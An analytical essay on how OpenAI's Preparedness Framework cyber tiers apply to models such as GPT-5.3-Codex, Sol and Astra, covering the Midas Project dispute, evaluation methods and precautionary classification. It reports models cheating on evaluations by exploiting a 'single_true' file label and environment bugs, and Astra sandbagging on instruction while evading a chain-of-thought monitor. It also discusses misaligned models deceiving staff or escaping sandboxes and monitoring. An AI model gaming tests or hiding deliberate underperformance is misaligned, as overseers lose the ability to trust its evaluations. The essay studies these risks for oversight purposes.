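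Sol is the closest real comparison to the imagined model. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, OpenAI found that Sol identified bugs and the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working chain by itself. OpenAI cited this as evidence that Sol was below Critical. The imagined model does produce complete chains, in two browsers. On a strict reading it still falls short of Critical, because two is not many and because it never gets full control of a machine. But it could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page, and billions of people use browsers. The wording doesn't settle this case. High fits the text better, though OpenAI would have trouble saying that it had ruled out Critical.

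A model that runs a whole attack using only known methods is easier to classify. For example, someone tells it to copy a company's customer records. It sends staff a fake login page, uses the passwords it collects, exploits a flaw the company has not patched, moves through the network and takes the data. This is almost exactly what OpenAI describes under High. The model finds no zero-days, and it meets every part of the novel-attack condition except novelty.

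A model that combines only old steps should be High, even if the combination is new. Real break-ins rarely combine the same steps in the same order, so if a new combination counted as a novel strategy, nearly all of them would be novel and the word would exclude almost nothing. This result is slightly uncomfortable, because a model that could rob thousands of companies at once with old techniques might do far more damage than one that invented a single new technique. It follows because OpenAI separates the tiers by whether the threat is new, not by how much damage it could do. The problem did not arise with Sol, because according to OpenAI it could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

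The last imagined model can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, but only if a human gives it a hint each day. A daily hint is human intervention, so the model does not meet the literal wording of the Critical threshold, but it does meet OpenAI's plainer version because nobody is guiding each step.

The content of the hint should decide whether the model counts as working without human intervention. In one of OpenAI's practice scenarios, a model had to take apart an unfamiliar program and use what it learned to break into a server. Earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses they needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex worked these out itself. If the daily hint supplies information like that, an expert is doing some of the hardest work, and the model should stay at High. Irregular's testers helped GPT-5.3-Codex differently, by restarting it when it gave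 up or asked for a hint it was not supposed to need. A short script could do that, and OpenAI's condition already assumes that the model has tools. A model that needs only an occasional prompt to continue should count as working without human intervention, because any attacker could supply that prompt.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High threshold led to a public dispute before anyone had to apply the Critical one. The dispute was about what OpenAI must do once a model reaches High, especially its duty to guard against misalignment. Misalignment here means the possibility that the model works against its developer by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or trying to escape.

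The framework's table gives a description of the harm and a list of safeguards for each threshold. For High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect the model against theft, guard against misuse for external deployment, guard against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and contribute to better cyberdefence. The misalignment safeguard does not mention autonomy, but in the harm description OpenAI warns of models that, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could get past its sandboxes and monitoring.

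Long-range autonomy is OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyber-attack. This includes deceiving people if the plan requires it. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so it has no tiers.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it was monitoring the model's internal use only asynchronously, so the monitoring could flag harm but not prevent it. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. In a note, it added that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions.

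The Midas Project read the table more simply. It said that the model was High, that OpenAI was using it internally, and that the required safeguards did not appear to be in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

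OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It had to use proxies because it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy, as the system card acknowledged. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account from the Midas Project's side, notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

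Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. The company therefore had about eight weeks' warning to reread and amend that tier's safeguards.

### The claim under California law

The dispute had legal stakes because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

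Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law largely lets a developer choose what its framework says and change it as needed. He said OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publishing a one-sentence amendment before the release. Gallagher put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

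The claim also depends on whether the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. In February, Nolan described the framework's commitments as legally binding under Californian law, but in July described the framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February. The July article returned to the dispute but mentioned no finding by the state.

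### Which reading the text supports

The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column that lists the safeguards is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk listed for High that involves a model getting past OpenAI's controls depends on long-range autonomy. If a model can't act by itself for long, the danger that the misalignment safeguards are meant to address may not arise.

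The wording still favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI wrote conditions into several safeguard entries, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", and could have added one for autonomy. The framework's entry for long-range autonomy also already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would largely repeat that rule, and it would be odd for OpenAI to repeat it for cybersecurity alone.

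Another table in the framework is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. It lists claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI can therefore argue in a Safeguards Report that a model has limited autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence, but limited autonomy is not obviously a reason to skip the report. On this reading, OpenAI could have met its commitment by making the same argument in a report, although the argument might not have been very strong because only proxy tests supported it.

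The definitions also overlap. A model can reach High by automating whole cyber-attacks, and long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out something like a cyber-attack without human direction. A model that reaches High this way therefore already meets most of the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's extra condition would mainly exempt models that reached High by finding and exploiting flaws, or that could run an attack only when it didn't involve deceiving anyone.

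OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate end-to-end operations, but also that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. These statements are consistent, but OpenAI treated its uncertainty much more cautiously when choosing the tier than when deciding which safeguards the tier required. Its own system card said the model's performance in the practice networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

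None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous to use inside OpenAI. The company's monitoring, which may be weak evidence, suggested a low propensity for misalignment. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved later models, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But it is much harder for OpenAI to argue that those later models lacked such autonomy, because they reportedly operated by themselves for days. Johnston asked where their safeguards were.

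By September, OpenAI was describing internal monitors that could automatically stop a model's unauthorised actions, which is roughly what the February system had lacked. OpenAI promised in February to add the autonomy condition to its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of that framework. If OpenAI uses the rewrite to add the condition, it will also need a better test for long-range autonomy than the proxies it used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

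## How capability evaluations lead to a classification

OpenAI's finding about a model depends on which version it tests, how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, and how reliable the results are.

### Which models OpenAI has to test

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that only its own staff use if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. An old model can also need new tests if OpenAI publishes its weights or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), because people might then bring out abilities that the first tests missed.

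Smaller models usually get less scrutiny. When OpenAI makes a compact version of a model that was below High, it ordinarily assumes that the compact version is below High too. OpenAI used similar reasoning for Critical in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It ran its main test for Critical cyber capability on Sol, the largest of three models, and applied the result to the other two, Terra and Luna, because they had scored lower on its hacking challenges.

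Models also change during training. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it tests a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training. Checkpoints matter most for the Critical tier, which imposes requirements during development. A company that tested only finished models might discover only after training that a model had needed protection for months.

### From scores to a finding

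For each automated test, OpenAI sets a result in advance, which it calls an indicative score. For High in biology, it bases these scores on how well human experts do. The questions in one test cover virology experiments and come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. A group of 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the indicative score at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 55.8%.

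Astra passed three of the four tests for High in biology and failed the fourth, on correcting errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests Astra passed had become too easy to be informative. It still treated Astra as High, as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change the finding.

The indicative scores for Critical are less certain. OpenAI set those for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the task difficult. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, so far below the indicative score of 0.60 that the exact cutoff hardly matters. Astra came closer on an older test, scoring 0.528 against 0.600, and would have passed if the indicative score had been somewhat lower.

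After receiving the Capabilities Report, the Safety Advisory Group may end its inquiry if no automated test reaches its indicative score. If some do, the group still has to weigh the rest of the evidence and may ask for a deep dive. This saves experts' time for the models most likely to need it, but it also means an inquiry can end on the results of the tests that are easiest to run.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

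Refusals can hide almost all of a model's ability. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported results from RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on business software. GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI built for security specialists, completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them, even in a version for approved defenders.

OpenAI accounts for refusals in two ways. It can test a variant of the model that almost never refuses, as it did for several of the Critical biology tests, or it can count every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 63.3% without the refusal adjustment and 90.0% with it. The indicative score was 80%, so Astra passed only with the adjustment. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions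 wrong.

Elicitation also takes computing power and time. For Astra's hardest hacking tests, OpenAI used a very high reasoning setting and let the model direct up to 64 helper agents. Under the framework, testers should also match their methods to the access that attackers will have. For example, if OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, testers should fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

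OpenAI treats the resulting score as a lower bound because a better prompt, a longer run or different tools might have turned a failure into a success. Irregular's results for Sol show how much scores can vary. In July 2026, Sol solved about 5% of the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a test in which models attack real software and hardware. In Irregular's later comparison, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol solved 17% of a different set of challenges. The July score may have understated Sol's ability, or the second set may have suited it better.

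### How tests go wrong

Capability tests quickly become saturated, meaning that new models solve nearly all the tasks. For Sol, OpenAI used 63 hacking challenges that it had picked because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7% five months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released. A saturated test can still confirm that a model is High, but it can't show how close the model is to Critical. OpenAI retired this test before assessing Astra.

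A model may also have seen the answers during training, which is known as contamination. OpenAI suspected this on ExploitBench, where a model has to build attacks from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. This is a useful skill, since real attackers also reuse old flaws, but it relies on memory, which the test was not meant to measure.

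Some scores reflect mistakes in the test itself. In one biology test, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from groups of five. They weren't meant to know that each group contained only one, but OpenAI found that some development versions had worked this out from a label in the test's files that included the phrase "single_true". Mistakes can also lower scores. The finished Astra scored 0.0% on this test, below Sol's 7.6%, although picking one protein at random would presumably be right 20% of the time. Such a low score suggests the test was measuring something other than knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has since retired the test.

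Models also sometimes cheat on evaluations. METR tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete by itself, but did not consider the result robust because it detected so much cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to deal with than refusal, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI tested for the ability by instructing Sol and Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring system checked each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor detected nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On programming tasks, it detected none of Astra's.

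OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade the monitors. They show ability but are weak evidence about propensity. For Sol, the evidence on propensity was fairly reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly and found that its accuracy did not drop.

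The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a related change in Astra. It estimated that Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on maths problems when it writes out no reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This means Astra can solve about half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes. When a model can do more reasoning without writing it out, a monitor has less to read. The institute cautioned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

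The possibility of covert sandbagging weakens the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because both rest on low scores. In self-improvement, for instance, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the indicative score for High. Counting refusals as correct answers doesn't correct for covert sandbagging, because a model that sandbags covertly doesn't refuse. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is not weakened, since a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming. There is no sign that Astra sandbagged on any of these tests, but OpenAI is less able to check than it was with Sol.

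### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High

The evidence that Sol had reached High was strong. Sol had saturated the hacking challenges and did slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model can find and exploit known kinds of weakness in web applications.

OpenAI relied mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP to decide whether Sol was Critical. Sol received the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. It had to choose where to look, discard misleading results and turn a flaw into an attack. A system outside Sol's control checked its claims, and a crash counted only as a lead.

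OpenAI reported that Sol found credible memory flaws in hardened software and in some cases gained a degree of control over the program. Sol used one flaw to get a controlled foothold, where GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the software. But Sol never built a complete working attack on any of the targets. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more effort, since Sol could search widely without trouble.

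Sol failed even though people supervised and redirected it during these campaigns. The zero-day condition for Critical rules out human intervention, so failing with help is stronger evidence that Sol does not meet the condition than failing without it would be. However, the test covered a limited set of programs in their standard configurations, with the tools OpenAI had in July.

VulnLMP is relevant to the zero-day condition, but the UK AI Security Institute provided better evidence on whether Sol could carry out a whole attack from a general goal. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Sol completed all 32 steps of an attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It never completed the attack on a second network, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. The institute judged that Sol could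 attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. It warned that its practice networks were much simpler than real ones.

Irregular found a smaller improvement over GPT-5.5. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and none of the Elite ones, and Irregular described its abilities as on par with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Irregular also found that Sol still struggled against hardened targets and with operational security (staying hidden during an attack). The institute's result could partly be luck, because each model had only ten attempts. The two tests also measure different things, so Sol may have improved more at carrying an attack through a network than at finding new flaws.

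High seems the right tier for Sol on this evidence. The claim that it was below Critical is less certain because it depends heavily on one private test, although the outside results also support it.

### What put Astra at Critical

In early August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical classification for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that tier. Astra's best-known result was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tested. A model gets five attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and one success earns full marks for that flaw, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Astra succeeded on every attempt. The test also supplies a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it measures whether a model can exploit known flaws rather than discover new ones.

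Because of the suspected contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. It reported that Astra took control of the engine much more often than Sol while producing far less text. During this test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. These two discoveries are better evidence for the zero-day condition than the benchmark scores, since Astra had no description to work from. But V8 is only one part of a browser, and ExploitBench does not reproduce all the defences of a complete browser.

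The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own security experts watched Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. The experts could step in for safety or to check results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra started with a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. In the browser test, it found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had an attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts then determined that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

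The request to adapt the browser attack hardly counts as human intervention, because the experts did not tell Astra how to get past the missing protections.

Other tests show a similar jump from Sol to Astra, though not everywhere. OpenAI ran SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench, and Irregular ran the rest.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
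| Sandbox Bench: breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite challenges only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with several stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |

Nearly all of the published evidence for the Critical classification concerns zero-days. This includes Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's maintainers. In the expert-led tests, Astra had the source code, which attackers often don't have. The SRE-Bench result suggests that Astra can also work without it.

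There is much less evidence on novel attacks against hardened targets. CyScenarioBench is the closest match, and Astra did far better on it than Sol, but success there doesn't show that the strategy was new or that the targets were hardened. Astra was also no better than Sol at evasion, which matters a great deal when people are monitoring the network. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the rating is about unknown flaws, so the company probably relied on the zero-day condition.

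### Irregular's result and OpenAI's

Irregular reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but OpenAI says that Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both can be true, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. Irregular may also mean something stricter by "fully hardened".

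Irregular's browser result depended on how the test was set up. Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for the test. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Astra did escape the sandbox in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's result should carry more weight in judging whether Astra can break any hardened target, because one success is enough to show that. Irregular's result is more relevant to whether Astra can break "many" such systems. Astra failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges in FrontierCyber, although it broke into a widely used database system and found a way to alter text messages on an up-to-date phone. It is reasonable to conclude that Astra meets the zero-day condition, but the evidence that it can break many hardened systems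 is weaker than the evidence that it can break one.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI withheld the names of the products in its expert-led tests, their detailed configurations and the way the attacks worked. It had good reason to, since many people may still have been using vulnerable versions. But without these details, outsiders can't judge how hardened the targets were or confirm that the experts gave no useful hints. OpenAI described the targets as "including" a browser and an operating system kernel, so there may have been others that Astra failed to break. It also didn't say how many times it ran each test.

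Sol and Astra are also hard to compare on the tests that mattered most. OpenAI retired VulnLMP before assessing Astra and replaced it with the other automated tests and the expert-led ones. The published results don't show how Astra would have done on VulnLMP or how Sol would have done in the expert-led tests. Results from the tests given to both models suggest a large real difference in capability, so the change of method probably doesn't explain the change of tier.

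Some of this may become checkable as maintainers fix the flaws. For example, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model the company announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), to find new flaws in V8. Google issued a fix and a public reference number, which confirm that the flaw they cover is real but don't show how much of the work the model did by itself.

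### The specialised cyber models

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a difficult case for the tier system. OpenAI rated it High, but it found serious flaws in important software, including at least five in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel (The Hacker News, 2026). If the Critical tier depended only on the number and importance of the flaws a model found, GPT-5.6-Cyber would look closer to that tier than Astra does.

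The difference may come from how much people helped. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) described OpenAI's researchers as using the model to find bugs, whereas Astra worked for many hours without expert guidance. It also matters how far each attack got. Help Net Security wrote that the V8 flaws could be combined to escape the browser's sandbox, but The Hacker News specified the V8 heap sandbox, an inner barrier around the engine's memory. An attacker who gets past it is still inside the browser's outer sandbox, which Astra escaped in OpenAI's test.

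OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and rated it Critical. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. ETV Bharat reported that the 588 new Linux kernel flaws GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit were part of a total of 948, compared with 166 for Sol on the same testing system. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%.

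The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber covers more systems than the evidence for Astra. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* named GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins among the targets in RemoteExploitBench. Many companies use these programs to store code, hold data and build software. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested the model in a mock power plant. It found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the devices that protect electrical equipment. That software is closer to the usual meaning of a critical system than a browser is.

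The evidence on autonomy is weaker. CNA describes the model as helping researchers, and a team that steers a model towards promising code could find many flaws even if the model couldn't work alone. OpenAI documented little human help for Astra, but tested it on only a few targets. These reports on GPT-6 Cyber cover more targets but don't establish that the model needed little help. Mozilla's ratings do give outsiders a maker's confirmation of how serious the flaws in a named product are, which they lacked for Astra.

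### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies less on fixed scores and has no cyber threshold, but cyber results can still affect a release. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks and could find zero-day vulnerabilities and build working exploits with little human steering. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted partners because of these abilities.

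Google DeepMind has used early-warning evaluations to cover the gap between rounds of testing. It sets an alert score below the Critical Capability Level. A model that reaches the alert score may not have the dangerous capability yet, but a later version could acquire it before the company tests again. The approach gives the company time to prepare safeguards, but it also produces some false alarms. The amount of time depends on the margin between the alert score and the Critical Capability Level, and that margin is hard to choose when capability can jump between releases. For example, Sol could break one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, and Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks later, could break ten.

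## How sure a developer must be before it raises the tier

Test results often leave it unclear which side of a threshold a model is on, and the developer still has to pick a tier. It could wait until someone has shown that the model has the capability, or it could raise the tier as soon as it can no longer rule the capability out, meaning it can't show with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. The choice matters most when the tests are weak, because a poorly tested model will stay in the lower tier if the developer waits for proof but move up if the developer has to rule the capability out.

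Anthropic's policy in 2025 took the more cautious approach. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold or if it had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such default. OpenAI describes its finding as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It doesn't state how confident the Safety Advisory Group must be, or which tier a model belongs in while the group waits for more evidence. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which means few false alarms and few missed crossings. With imperfect tests, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and a developer that must rule capabilities out accepts more false alarms to miss fewer crossings.

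### What ten failures can rule out

A short run of failures proves little about what a model can do. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a hardened system 10 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the testers can rule out only success rates above about 26%.

With 50 failures and no successes, the upper limit drops to about 6%. Testers would need 299 straight failures to get it below 1%. At a 6% success rate, an attacker who made 12 attempts would have roughly a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

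The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. It also assumes that the testers elicited the model's full ability and that the target was as hard as the one specified in the threshold. Real tests rarely meet all of these conditions. If a model fails every time because it lacks one tool, testers learn little more from 10 attempts than from one, and an attacker who supplies the tool might succeed straight away. The uncertainty is therefore usually greater than the calculated figure.

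### The cost of being wrong

How much doubt a developer should accept depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly raising a model's tier does 1 unit of harm and wrongly leaving it in the lower tier does 20. If q is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected harm is 20 × q from leaving it in the lower tier and 1 × (1 − q) from raising it. The two are equal when q is 1/21, so the developer should raise the tier once the chance exceeds about 5%.

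This calculation assumes that the developer has only two options, that correct classifications cause no loss, that the higher tier's safeguards prevent the harm, and that the developer should minimise average loss. The ratio of 20 is invented. The cutoff would be about 17% with a ratio of 5, and 50% if the two errors were equally bad.

By the same formula, a developer that insists on being 95% sure before it raises a tier is acting as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That weighting would be hard to defend for tiers meant to prevent thousands of deaths.

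The 26% in the first illustration is a limit on the model's success rate, not the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. To calculate that chance, testers also need an estimate of it from before the tests. Suppose they start at 30%, and assume that a model that has crossed the threshold succeeds in 20% of attempts and that any other model always fails. After 5 failures, the chance that the model has crossed is still 12%, so they should raise the tier. After 10 failures it is 4%, and they can leave the tier unchanged. A colleague who started at 60% would be at 14% after the same 10 failures and would still want to raise the tier, so two careful people can disagree about the tier because their starting estimates differ, even when they agree on every test result.

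### Four precautionary cases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, its stronger set of protections, without having determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests used as proxies for this ability, including tests on acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

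This evidence shows that Opus 4 was a large step up from Sonnet 3.7, but not that a novice could use it to get a weapon. A developer waiting for proof of that would probably have left the model at ASL-2. The rule-out standard still doesn't move every new model up a tier. Claude Sonnet 4, which improved more modestly, stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

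After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, which became Opus 4, whether or not it had established a need for them. It did so partly to practice running them. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the product as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

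In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was able to automate whole attacks. Much of the doubt arose because the practice networks used to test the model had no defenses, and better networks might have shown whether it had this ability. OpenAI and the Midas Project later disagreed about which safeguards the High tier required, not about whether OpenAI should have applied it.

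OpenAI first announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the previous night. It cited internal evaluations from the past few days and expert assessments, but published no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days after its announcement, once Astra had built working attacks on hardened software.

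Unlike in the three earlier cases, OpenAI did more than treat Astra as if it were already in the higher tier. It moved testing into isolated environments, set monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever Astra worked as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

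This intermediate response has some basis in OpenAI's framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical. The instruction to halt further development appears separately, beside the Critical threshold itself. The text can therefore support stronger protections while the classification is in doubt, without clearly requiring a halt. A halt also costs far more than isolation and monitoring, so a developer might reasonably introduce those two measures at a 5% chance of Critical and halt only at a higher probability.

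### Ruling out automated research by survey

Ruling out a capability gets much harder when a model does too well on the tests used to rule it out. This happened to Anthropic in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's threshold for AI research at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out this ability, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites one task on which the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental supporting software, well above the cutoff of 100-fold.

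Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported in the system card that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the supporting software they expected in the near future.

The company defended its reliance on expert judgement by arguing that the threshold is very high and that benchmarks of short tasks don't measure the sustained, collaborative problem-solving a researcher's job requires. It also pointed out that developers already rely on expert judgement for other risks, such as when specialists test whether a model can help with weapons.

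Anthropic's strongest reason for treating Opus 4.6 as below the AI R&D-4 threshold is that its safeguards did not depend on the survey. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Because it was uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic prepared a Sabotage Risk Report to meet the second requirement anyway. It still acknowledged that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

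The most detailed criticism came from METR, a non-profit that reviewed the argument at Anthropic's invitation and saw the survey questions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected most strongly to the available answers. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as those who put it at 49%. Even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was below 5%, or below any other cutoff a cautious developer might use.

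METR also thought the survey's wording could push answers downwards. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the level at stake, and it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 employees initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw, but following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk can only shift the result towards lower risk.

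Staff may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them, a concern METR based partly on its own randomised trials with software developers. LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026) quoted estimates from the Opus 4.6 system card of the model's boost to productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700%. People who disagree this much about the model's current effect are unlikely to forecast reliably what it could do with better software.

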